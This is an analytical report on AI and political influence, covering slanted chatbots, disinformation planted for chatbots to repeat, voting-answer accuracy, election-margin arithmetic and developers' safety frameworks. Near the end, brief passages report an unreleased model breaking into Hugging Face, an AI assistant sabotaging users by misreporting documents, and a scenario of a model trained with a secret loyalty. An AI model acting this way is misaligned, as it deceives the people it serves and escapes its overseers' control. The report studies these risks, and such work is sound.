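In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with a model that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. People tended to move towards the model's slant, even when it ran against their own party's views. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats became less supportive after talking with the liberal model than with the neutral one (a regression coefficient of −0.85), and more supportive after talking with the conservative one (0.98). Republicans also became less supportive after talking with the liberal model (−0.79), but the conservative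 model had no significant effect on them, perhaps because many already agreed with it.

The experiment is a good measure of uplift because it compares a slanted chatbot with a neutral one instead of with no conversation. But the coefficients are not percentage points, and each is only two to three times its standard error, so the experiment is better evidence that a slant has an effect than of how large the effect is.

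*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a smaller test with 83 participants. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked with a balanced one. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the 95% interval for the 28-point difference is wide, from about 3 to 53 points. A chatbot that disagrees with everyone also differs from a politically slanted one, which would push some users away from their views and confirm others in theirs.

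A political tilt in a chatbot's answers might sway people partly because they do not expect one. In the British survey, 62% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reports a survey in another country in which more than 75% did, and nearly one in five said a chatbot had changed their opinion of an issue or a politician. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so the one-in-five figure is weak evidence that chatbots change opinions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research suggesting that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they think it is less biased than a human and less intent on persuading them.

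Outsiders can test a public chatbot for slant, which gives some protection. Researchers at Danish universities did so in early 2026 by asking models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen to take positions on statements from Danish voting-advice tests. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that voters should not use them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

However, a test of a model's average political position can miss bias on particular topics. Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that models that looked moderate overall had extreme positions on particular topics that cancelled each other out. An owner who tilted a model on one subject, such as a war or trade dispute, might barely change its average.

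Owners can also put AI into other features. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) points to the button on X that explains a post, which journalists and politicians might use to learn about a subject. It modelled how bias in such features could spread through a network but did not measure the effect on real users. None of these studies measured the effect of deliberate bias in a widely used chatbot on its users' opinions.

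### Planting stories for chatbots to find

An operator who doesn't control a model can try to influence the text it draws on. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false story published on enough websites may turn up in their results. State media can also end up in a model's training data, where its influence would be harder to trace because the answer would not cite a source.

In June 2024, NewsGuard tested whether ten chatbots would repeat 19 false stories from a Russian network of fake local news sites linked to John Mark Dougan. It gave each chatbot 57 prompts, and they repeated the false stories 32% of the time, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). Some cited Dougan's sites as reliable sources. But NewsGuard asked about each story in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and in the role of someone who wanted to produce disinformation.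 The 32% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often someone asking an honest question would get a false answer.

A second audit, in March 2025, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, then a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time, according to infoDOCKET (2025). When other researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 about known Kremlin claims, only 5% of the answers repeated the disinformation. The researchers saw little evidence that Russia was successfully "grooming" the models by flooding the internet with falsehoods.

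Newer chatbots have mostly done well. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several popular ones why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All of them rejected the premise, as did Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results. But Claude repeated false claims in a 2026 NewsGuard audit, according to the news site Decode39. One claim in the audit was that 450 Ukrainians die every month trying to cross a river into Hungary to avoid the draft. Eleven sites in the Pravda network, which had grown to nearly 300 sites, had spread it. Ukrainian officials reported 70 deaths across all the country's borders in four years.

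The tests used different stories and prompts, so the fall from a third to almost nothing is not reliable evidence of a trend. The tests also cannot measure how many people ask a chatbot about these stories. The age of a story probably matters a lot, because a chatbot can find a correction to an old falsehood but may find only the falsehood when the story is new.

### The fake video about James Talarico

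One of the two Storm-1516 videos mentioned earlier is an example of a new story. It appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. In it, a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, accused Talarico of misconduct. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported the next day that Zyon Lewis, the man the video claimed to show, said it was not him.

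Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. The month before, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms.

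Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article, blames a data void, meaning a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. Search engines had the same problem in the 2010s, when they returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects that few other sources covered. Brandt recommends that chatbots warn users when information is thin, as many search engines do. The Russian operators may not have been targeting chatbots, and may have just benefited from the way chatbots find information.

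Nobody has published a count of the people who saw the false answers. The first-day view count given earlier covers only the video on X. Brandt argues that the chatbots helped the story reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, but no figures support that yet. Most people who would ask whether Talarico had faced such an accusation had probably already heard the story, so the answers may have done more to make it credible than to spread it.

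That credibility could still matter, because checking facts is one of the main reasons Americans give for asking chatbots about elections. A doubtful voter who checked the story that morning could have come away believing it, and the effect on each such voter might be larger than that of the video alone. No one has tested this, and the number of people affected could be anywhere from a handful to many thousands.

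### Influence that nobody intends

A model can have political leanings that its developer did not choose, and these might influence people who only wanted information. Potter and colleagues raised this possibility in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), written before that year's American presidential election. All 18 models they tested favoured the Democratic nominee in a simulated vote. The researchers then had 935 registered voters discuss the candidates with a model over five exchanges. Nobody told the models to persuade, but the Democrat's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

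If all of that came from people switching sides, about two voters in a hundred switched. A chatbot that Lin and colleagues had instructed to argue for Harris had about the same effect. It would be surprising if a model that was not meant to persuade anyone shifted voters as much as one that was. The figure compares voters' answers before and after the conversation, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the candidates for a few minutes, or from voters giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

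Later evidence is mixed. In a randomised experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, models' own preferences made them politically persuasive even when people were only looking for information. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who used a chatbot to research issues such as immigration and climate change moved towards progressive views. But people who used a search engine moved about as far, so the chatbots did not seem to cause the change.

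Chatbots may also unintentionally influence different people in different directions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested whether models change their position to suit the user's wording. Swapping one politically loaded term for another, without changing the question, reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of cases for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Models also moved towards the user's stated ideology. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would have little net effect on an election, though it might make people more certain of what they already think.

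Influence is not always harmful. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's views change after talking with a model and after deliberating on the same subjects. The models had a substantial effect and tended to move people in the same direction as deliberation did. According to the paper, influence is more worrying when it favours one side, has no connection to the truth, or relies on deception.

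### How accurate are answers about voting?

A wrong answer about when or how to vote could keep someone from casting a valid vote without changing their opinions. Recent tests have found different rates of such answers, mainly because they used different definitions of failure.

The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common questions about registration, polling places and mail voting. In late 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained errors. A second round in early 2026 found no errors, although many answers were incomplete or failed to direct voters to their state's official website. Bode and Groome describe work by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who found that answers on voting procedures were mostly accurate, at about 92–95%.

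The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, got a less favourable result when it assessed 2,400 prompts and answers from six models. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the institute judged 29% of English answers to general questions inadequate, but only 6% were simply inaccurate, while 16% were incomplete or unclear and 6% were out of date. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day.

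OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers in English 89% of the time, while Muse Spark did so 61% of the time. Cheaper models tended to give less complete answers, so people who don't pay for a chatbot may get worse advice.

Spanish speakers also got worse answers. In the institute's test, 55% of Spanish answers were inadequate, almost twice the English share, and Greene found lower accuracy in Spanish too. Nobody designed these errors to stop people voting, but they could reduce turnout among Spanish speakers who rely on chatbots instead of official websites.

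The same models were good at rejecting false premises. When the institute asked leading questions, such as how many noncitizens vote without getting caught, 91% of English answers refuted the premise and about 1% supported it.

### Are chatbots worse than searching?

People who could not ask a chatbot would mostly use a search engine, so that is the right comparison for judging what AI adds. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 1,147 British participants to research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model. Participants rated true and false statements about four issues on a seven-point scale, researched two of the issues, and then rated the statements again.

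Chatbot users and search users both became better at telling true statements from false ones. Research improved this ability by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, and search users in about 20. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, similarly found in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety that people who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, and about as much as those who used Google.

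The British result is less conclusive than it sounds. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, well beyond the range of −0.05 to 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Chatbots could still be worse by up to a third of the benefit of doing research, or better by up to half of it.

In a second experiment with 1,711 people, instructing the model to be persuasive or to agree with the user made no detectable difference to how much people improved at distinguishing true statements from false ones. The researchers told the persuasive model to argue for a side chosen at random, so if it pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it, the two effects could cancel out. That could explain why this experiment found no difference when the persuasion experiments found large effects.

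The experiments also tested ordinary chatbots under fairly normal conditions. Luettgau and colleagues left out models known for a strong political slant, which they say might have larger effects. Their chatbots mostly could not search the web, so the study could not detect the effect of stories planted online. Its results are good evidence that ordinary chatbots do not make people less informed, but they provide little evidence about chatbots that someone has deliberately slanted or fed false stories.

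Users can also protect themselves by asking more than one model. This works best when models make different mistakes. If Muse Spark gives the wrong date for an election, GPT-5.5 will probably give the right one, and a tilt in one company's model would stand out against the others. It works less well when models lean the same way, as the 18 in *Hidden Persuaders* did, or draw on the same sources. A Texan who checked the Talarico story with Gemini and then with Copilot that morning could have received the same false answer twice.

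## How large would an effect have to be to matter?

In an election, an effect matters if it changes who wins, so how large it must be depends on how close the race is.

Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by m percentage points. Each voter who switches from A to B narrows the gap by two votes, so B wins once slightly more than m/2 per cent of voters switch. A supporter of A who stays at home or votes for a third candidate narrows the gap by only one vote, so an operation that discourages A's supporters from voting has to affect twice as many people as one that converts them to B.

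### Wisconsin in 2016

Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by 0.77 points, or about 23,000 votes out of nearly 3 million. An operation that switched 0.385% of voters, about 11,400 people, from Clinton to Trump would have decided the state.

That alone would not have decided the presidency. Clinton also needed Michigan and Pennsylvania, which Trump won by 0.23 and 0.72 points. In total, about 39,000 switched votes across the three states would have changed the result, out of about 137 million cast nationally. (Eady and colleagues call Wisconsin Trump's closest win, but it was the widest of these three.)

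If a conversation with a chatbot switches 2 voters in 100, an operation would have to talk to 19% of Wisconsin's voters, or about 570,000 people, to switch 0.385% of them. That rate is close to the change in voting intentions that Lin and colleagues measured immediately after their pro-Harris conversations. If only a third of the effect lasted until election day, the operation would have to talk to 58% of the state's voters.

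No known operation has come near that. The campaign that texted 1.1 million Wisconsin voters in 2026 got about 10,000 replies. If 2 in 100 of the people who replied had switched their vote, that would have been 200 people, less than 2% of the number needed to change the state's result in 2016.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other cases. The switching rates are assumptions, and so is the 50% in the last row.

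| Case | Share of voters reached | Assumed switches per 100 people reached | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every voter sees an advertisement for a chatbot | 0.9% | 2 | 0.035 pp |
| Voters use a tilted chatbot for election information, at the October 2026 rate | 8% | 1 | 0.16 pp |
| Enough conversations to decide Wisconsin | 19% | 2 | 0.77 pp |
| Half of voters use a tilted chatbot | 50% | 1 | 1.0 pp |

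The first row uses the response that Chen and colleagues got from an advertisement offering people a dollar to talk. Even if every voter saw the advertisement, the margin would move by only 1/22 of what was needed in Wisconsin. In the last row, the chatbot is half as persuasive but moves the margin almost 30 times as far, because people already use it.

That row is also the most speculative, because far fewer than half of voters ask chatbots about elections and nobody has measured how many votes a tilted chatbot would switch. The calculation assumes that the tilt always favours the same candidate and that no rival chatbot tilts the other way.

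An operation that worked by changing turnout would also need a large audience. A disputed estimate by Kim and colleagues is that voter-suppression advertisements cut turnout by 1.86 points among those who saw them. At that rate, the advertisements would have had to reach about 60% of Clinton's supporters in Wisconsin, and none of Trump's, to produce his margin there.

The same arithmetic applies to the main study of Russian Twitter posts. Eady and colleagues compared their estimates with Trump's 0.77-point margin and found that the effect was almost certainly smaller. But their measure counts people who switched between Clinton and Trump, so it should be compared with half the margin, 0.385%. The upper end of their interval, 0.78, is about twice that.

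The study's conclusion still holds for Wisconsin if the posts affected only Twitter users, because the upper limit across all adults is then about 0.16%, less than half of what was needed. This assumes that Wisconsin resembled the rest of the country and that the study's other assumptions hold.

### How often are elections that close?

American presidential elections are close more often than the national vote suggests. The decisive state is the one whose loss would have cost the winner a majority in the Electoral College. In 6 of the 32 elections from 1900 to 2024 (1916, 1948, 1960, 2000, 2016 and 2020), the winner carried that state by less than 1 percentage point.

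This gives a rough estimate of how often a small effect would decide an election. If margins between zero and 1 point are all equally likely, and either side is equally likely to be ahead, an operation that moved every state's margin by 1 point would change the winner in about one election in 11. In the other close elections, its candidate would have won anyway. Under the same assumptions, an operation that moved the margin by 0.035 points, as in the first row of the table, would change the winner in about one election in 300.

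These estimates rest on only six close elections, so the true chances could easily be half or twice as large. A small shift in votes can still decide an election, even if that is unlikely. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 269 switched votes would have changed the result.

Other countries have had similarly close national elections. Peru's presidential run-offs in 2016 and 2021 were each decided by about a quarter of a percentage point, and South Korea's 2022 presidential election by 0.73 points. Control of a legislature can depend on even fewer votes. In 2024, Republicans won the US House of Representatives by 220 seats to 215, and they won their three closest districts by a total of about 7,300 votes.

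An operator can't fully exploit this, because polls are often wrong by several points. It can guess which states will be competitive but not which one will be decided by a few thousand votes, so it has to spread its effort over many places, most of which turn out not to matter.

### Why most studies would miss a decisive effect

An effect big enough to decide Wisconsin would be too small for almost any study to detect. In a simple experiment with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

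**n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²**

where p is the share voting for the candidate and d is the effect, both written as proportions. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of reporting an effect that does not exist, and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a near-even vote, p is 0.5. To detect an effect of 0.4 points, slightly more than the share that had to switch in Wisconsin, d is 0.004 and each group needs about 245,000 people.

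| Effect on the candidate's share | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 12 pp | 270 |
| 2 pp | 9,800 |
| 1 pp | 39,000 |
| 0.4 pp | 245,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people a study needs, because the formula squares the effect. An experiment with a few hundred people can therefore detect the 12-point shifts in attitude that chatbots produce, but a study of 1,496 Twitter users could not detect a shift that would decide an election. Even the experiment that removed political advertisements from Facebook could rule out only shifts of more than about 1.4% of people, over three times the Wisconsin threshold.

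Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by asking participants beforehand how they plan to vote. If those answers explained three quarters of the variation in final votes, each group would need about 61,000 people instead of 245,000. But in a field experiment, most people assigned to see a message may never notice it. If only one in ten notices it, the average effect is a tenth as large, and the experiment needs a hundred times as many people.

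Secret ballots also make effects on vote choice harder to detect than effects on turnout. With a trial the size of Acronym's, which had two million voters, researchers could use official records to detect a change in turnout of about 0.2 points if they split the voters evenly. But to measure vote choice they have to ask people whom they voted for, and nobody has surveyed two million people.

It is more practical to measure reach and effect per person separately and multiply them, as in the table of cases above. An experiment with 10,000 people in each group can measure a switching rate of 2 in 100, even though no affordable experiment could detect the effect of having that conversation with a fifth of a state's people.

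### Primaries and referendums

A decisive effect is easier to achieve in a primary, because fewer people vote and party labels don't help them choose between the candidates. In a primary with 100,000 voters and two candidates 2 points apart, about 1,000 people would have to switch to change the result. If 5 in 100 conversations switched a vote, an operation would need about 20,000 conversations. That rate is an assumption, based on the larger effects that human campaigns seem to have in primaries.

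In a two-round election with many candidates, the important gap may be between second and third place. In the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the Constitutional Court later annulled, Elena Lasconi beat Marcel Ciolacu for second place and a spot in the run-off by 2,740 votes out of more than 9 million. If about 1,400 of her voters had switched to Ciolacu, he would have advanced instead. Public attention went to Georgescu's large and sudden rise, but a far smaller effect could have changed his run-off opponent.

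A two-option referendum follows the same rule as a two-candidate race, but voters may have weaker loyalties. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 by 3.8 points, so 1.9% of voters, about 635,000 people, would have had to switch to reverse the result. Colombia's voters rejected a peace agreement the same year by 0.4 points, and about 27,000 switched votes would have approved it. In Moldova's 2024 referendum on joining the European Union, about 5,300 switched votes would have reversed the result.

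If conversations switched 5 in every 100 voters they reached, and the effect lasted until the vote, they would have had to reach 38% of voters in Britain, 7% in Moldova and 4% in Colombia to change the outcome of each referendum. A referendum result can also be harder to reverse than an election result, since a country may not vote on the question again for decades.

Some referendums require a minimum turnout. In Italy, a vote to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of eligible voters take part, so opponents of repeal can win by persuading people to stay at home. An influence operation could therefore succeed without changing anyone's view of the law.

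### Unrest and decisions by a few officials

A small share of the population is enough for a riot. If 10 million people hear a false story and one in 10,000 takes to the streets because of it, 1,000 people turn up. An opinion poll would not detect a change of 0.01 percentage points. People may also join because they already hold a strong view, as most of the extra petition signers did.

Small differences can matter a lot when people decide what to do by watching others. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One needs nobody else, one needs one other person, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. But if the person who needed one other now needs two, only the first person riots, although the average willingness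 to riot has hardly changed.

An operation could therefore have a large effect by influencing one person, or no effect even if it influences many. This makes it hard to set a threshold for unrest based on average attitudes. It also makes an operation's results hard to predict, even for the operator.

When a few officials make a decision, changing one vote can be enough to change the outcome. Suppose a nine-member board is about to vote 5–4, and an operator has a 5% chance of changing the vote of each member of the majority. If those chances are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one member switches, which would reverse the result as long as the attempt doesn't lose any of the other four votes. A method that changes one vote in 20 would have to reach a huge number of people to decide a national election.

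The 5% is only an illustration. The experiments on AI persuasion tested members of the public, mostly on questions where changing their minds would have no consequences for them. Officials know more about the subject, have advisers, and may answer to a party or an employer, but an operator could spend months on each of them. There are no comparable experiments with officials, so the size of the effect is unknown.

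### What companies' rules treat as dangerous

AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. It rated each risk from "low", meaning not yet a significant problem, to "critical".

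According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion based mainly on how persuasive people judged its messages to be, rather than how much the messages changed attitudes, so the rating could have been much too high or too low.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on three other areas of capability. The company said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The disclosures of influence operations described earlier come from such investigations.

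The critic Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI no longer even included persuasion among its subjects for further research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators rather than a core risk of its models.

Persuasion partly returned in May 2026 with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It has three levels for each of the others (cyberattacks, loss of control, and biological and chemical weapons) but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and believes monitoring models after release may work better than testing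 them beforehand.

The framework's general definition of severe harm includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An operation that switched 11,400 votes in Wisconsin would meet neither threshold. Election interference could still qualify because the definition also covers other severe harms, but the framework doesn't specify how large the effect would have to be.

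OpenAI's approach is still based on its Preparedness Framework, which may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced a rewrite in August, after its Astra model neared the critical level for cyber capability and an unreleased model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still referred to the April 2025 version. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement.

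In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The current wording appears to be in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and would probably cause additional harm on a severe scale as a result.

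"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so the rule is close to a test of uplift. But it doesn't define "substantially" or "severe" in numbers, and Google DeepMind describes the level as exploratory. To study manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to a model told to steer them, a model not explicitly told to, or a comparison group without AI, then measures their attitudes and behaviour. The experiment produces an effect size, but the framework doesn't specify what size would be too large.

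That leaves the decision to the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reviews the update and finds it an improvement overall, but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### What the European code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs describe the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't.

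The code defines harmful manipulation partly as distorting behaviour or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This covers both a national election and a nine-member board. The definition singles out long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect, but it doesn't specify an effect size, share of voters or number of people.

Thresholds for harmful manipulation by AI are still undeveloped. In its template *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that a measurable level should be defined for this risk but leaves the space blank. It is more specific about other risks. For cyberattacks, it proposes a first level at which a model solves, half the time, problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. For chemical and biological weapons, it refers to attacks that cause more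 than 100 deaths.

None of these rules states an effect size for persuasion, and a single number for persuasiveness would not be enough, because the number of people reached also matters. A rule that requires substantial changes in belief might include a persuasive conversation that few people have but exclude a slight bias in a chatbot that half of voters use.

Developers of popular chatbots are well placed to estimate the combined effect, because they can test how much a model changes people's views and see how many users ask it about politics. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release makes sense for covert operators, because nobody can know their reach in advance. It makes less sense for political bias in the model itself, since a developer could measure that bias before release and it would reach every user who asked about the election.

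## Which threat models survive the evidence of weak effects?

A threat model describes who would use AI, against whom, how, and to what harmful end. Past operations achieved little, mostly because few people saw them and many of those who did already had firm opinions. How much this record counts against a threat model depends on what AI would have to change for an operation to work, and on whether there is evidence that AI does change it.

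| Threat model | What AI would have to change | What the evidence shows | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced posts | Reach | AI raises output and cuts costs, but most known operations still had small audiences | Mostly not |
| Personalised messages | Effect per person | Usually no better than a good generic message | Mostly not |
| Covert one-to-one conversation | Reach and cost | Large effects that fade over months; AI is much cheaper than staff, but about one invited person in 100 talks | For small groups, yes; for national elections, not yet |
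| Coordinated fake personas | Effect per person, by faking public agreement | Perceived majorities move opinions a little; no one has measured a real swarm | Unproven |
| Planted stories | Reach, through influencers and real outlets | Stories change what people discuss for a week or two; AI has mostly played a supporting role | Yes, but AI adds little so far |
| Slanted chatbots | Effect per person, since people already ask | Slanted models move opinions in experiments; no one has measured this in a widely used chatbot | Yes, and more so as use grows |
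| Pressure on a few decision-makers | Effect per person and cost | No persuasion experiments with officials | Open |

AI has most clearly lowered costs, which helps an operator only if cost was the obstacle. Cheaper articles do little for a fake news site without readers. An operator who already has a list of people willing to talk benefits a great deal, because AI makes it cheaper to hold those conversations. There is least evidence that AI has changed persistence.

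### Can a fake crowd change minds?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could make influence operations much more effective by faking public agreement. The article, which *Science* later published, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adapt to how people respond. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

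People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and Schroeder and colleagues think people rely on this more than on evidence. An operator could place personas in many separate communities and have them chat like ordinary members for months, then express the same view in different words. This would look like independent agreement to other members. Some of them would adopt the view and repeat it, so the agreement would become partly real.

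Crowds often judge well because their members make different mistakes, which cancel out. A thousand personas run by one operator express only one judgement, so anyone who counts them as a thousand separate judgements overestimates the evidence.

Schroeder and colleagues contrast swarms with the Internet Research Agency, whose reliance on human staff limited how quickly and cheaply it could adapt. The agency still posted millions of tweets, but few reached typical users. A swarm would have to get into communities that the agency's trolls never reached, and more accounts alone would not do that. The article presents the harms of swarms as possibilities that depend on how platforms rank posts and moderate accounts.

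It is also unclear whether anyone has built such a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which concerns Africa, distinguishes swarms from simple botnets and from fake personas that people direct. It concludes that the components exist in early form but finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are in widespread use. People seem to have directed the fake influencers in the operations described earlier.

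The argument holds only if fake accounts change what people think others believe, and if that in turn changes what people believe themselves.

There is good evidence that fake accounts can mislead people about public opinion. *Forged Examples as Disinformation* (Zerback and Töpfl, 2021) found that just a few forged comments could bias readers' impressions of what the public thinks. Only one kind of advance warning protected readers, and its effect soon wore off. But if a few comments are enough, human staff could already write them. AI would mainly help an operator place a few comments in many more discussions.

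The effect on people's own opinions is smaller. In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) told 234 Americans that a randomly chosen share of the public, between 20% and 80%, supported a policy. Support was about 8 percentage points higher among people told 80% than among those told 20%. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade agreements, 6.3 for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing of elections, and only the free trade result was statistically significant. Free trade divided people less along party lines than the other two issues did, and more people were unsure what others thought about it. The effect was smallest among people with strong opinions.

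LSE EUROPP describes another experiment, in which people who saw polls of what others thought held similar opinions to people who had not seen them. On vaccination, those who revised their view of public opinion after seeing a poll also tended to change their own view, but this correlation does not show that one change caused the other.

Rothschild and Malhotra found that, on average, each additional point of perceived support adds about 0.135 points of real support. Suppose a swarm reaches 5% of voters and convinces them that a policy is 10 points more popular than they had thought. Support would rise by 1.35 points among those voters and by about 0.07 points across the electorate. Even if every new supporter also switched their vote, that would be less than a fifth of the switching needed to change the result in Wisconsin in 2016.

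A self-reinforcing cascade would change this only slightly. If people noticed the real increase in support, each new point would add another 0.135 points, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.135), or 1.16 times the original effect. This calculation uses an average, so it would not apply to a community that suddenly tips once enough members seem to agree, like the crowd in Granovetter's example. The calculation may also overstate the effect, since people probably trust a published poll more than a comment thread.

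Unlike a poll, a persistent swarm could argue back. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss questions in a group chat with three AI agents. On factual questions, people's opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them from the start. On questions of value, which are closer to most political disputes, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

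That experiment does not isolate the effect of agreement, because three opponents also make more arguments than one. Its main comparison measured how far opinions moved in either direction, and some people became more certain of their original view. This often happened when the agents seemed repetitive or scripted, which made people suspect coordinated pressure, so a badly run swarm could strengthen the views it was meant to change.

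A bot can influence people who recognise it as a bot. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2% of participants who could follow a bot in an experimental network did so at least once, and over half of them followed it for all three rounds. But this bot was helping people form more accurate beliefs, and it did not have to compete for attention with the other content on a real platform.

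In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards with a short message from either an apparent person or an obvious bot. They followed 2,442 cases, including a control group. The awards did not make people post more, but users replied more often to the apparent person. The experiment avoided politics and tested praise rather than argument, so it provides little evidence about persuasion. The replies suggest that passing as human helps an account start a conversation.

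### Why averages say little about small targets

An operation may target a parliamentary committee, the reporters who cover a war, or a community of exiles. Studies of whole populations would miss even a large effect on such a group. If 20,000 of a country's 10 million voters belong to a diaspora, and an operation moves their opinions by 10 percentage points, the national average moves by 0.02 points. A random sample of 1,496 people, the size of the main Twitter study, would include about three members of the diaspora and probably no one from a 30-member committee. Averages also don't show how one person would respond to months of individual attention.

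AI saves more when a group is too large for staff to give each member individual attention, but small enough for an operator to identify its members, than when it is very small. An intelligence service that wants to influence nine board members can already assign someone to each of them. But talking once a week for a year with each of 5,000 local politicians, journalists and activists would cost about $940,000 at $3.60 in wages per conversation, the earlier estimate for online workers. A model could do it for $13,000, at 5 cents per conversation. Getting so many people to keep replying would be harder than paying for the conversations.

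A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on how AI affects decisions. It estimated that complaints written by AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people. This setting is closer to lobbying an official than a policy survey is, because the people who decide on complaints have a reason to resist. But complaints are usually minor, and better writing may simply have made valid claims clearer.

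The report also lists an experiment on sabotage in which 108 participants worked for half an hour with documents of 40,000 words. AI raised their error rate by 40 percentage points, even though they had a financial incentive. The experiment didn't include a human saboteur for comparison, but the result suggests that an AI assistant could steer officials by misreporting the contents of their documents, without arguing for anything. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, describes government as the most worrying place for this. In one of its scenarios, a foreign state tampers with a model's training to give it a secret loyalty. The post makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and the danger it describes is hypothetical.

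Harassment is another way to affect a few people without changing opinions. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of personas could send a journalist or politician abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to the replies. The target might withdraw from public life before anyone identified the campaign. They give no measurements, but harassment avoids the main weakness of mass-produced propaganda, which is that most voters never see it. A journalist is likely to see messages sent to them directly, and the number of messages is part of the harm.

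### Weak actors and strong states

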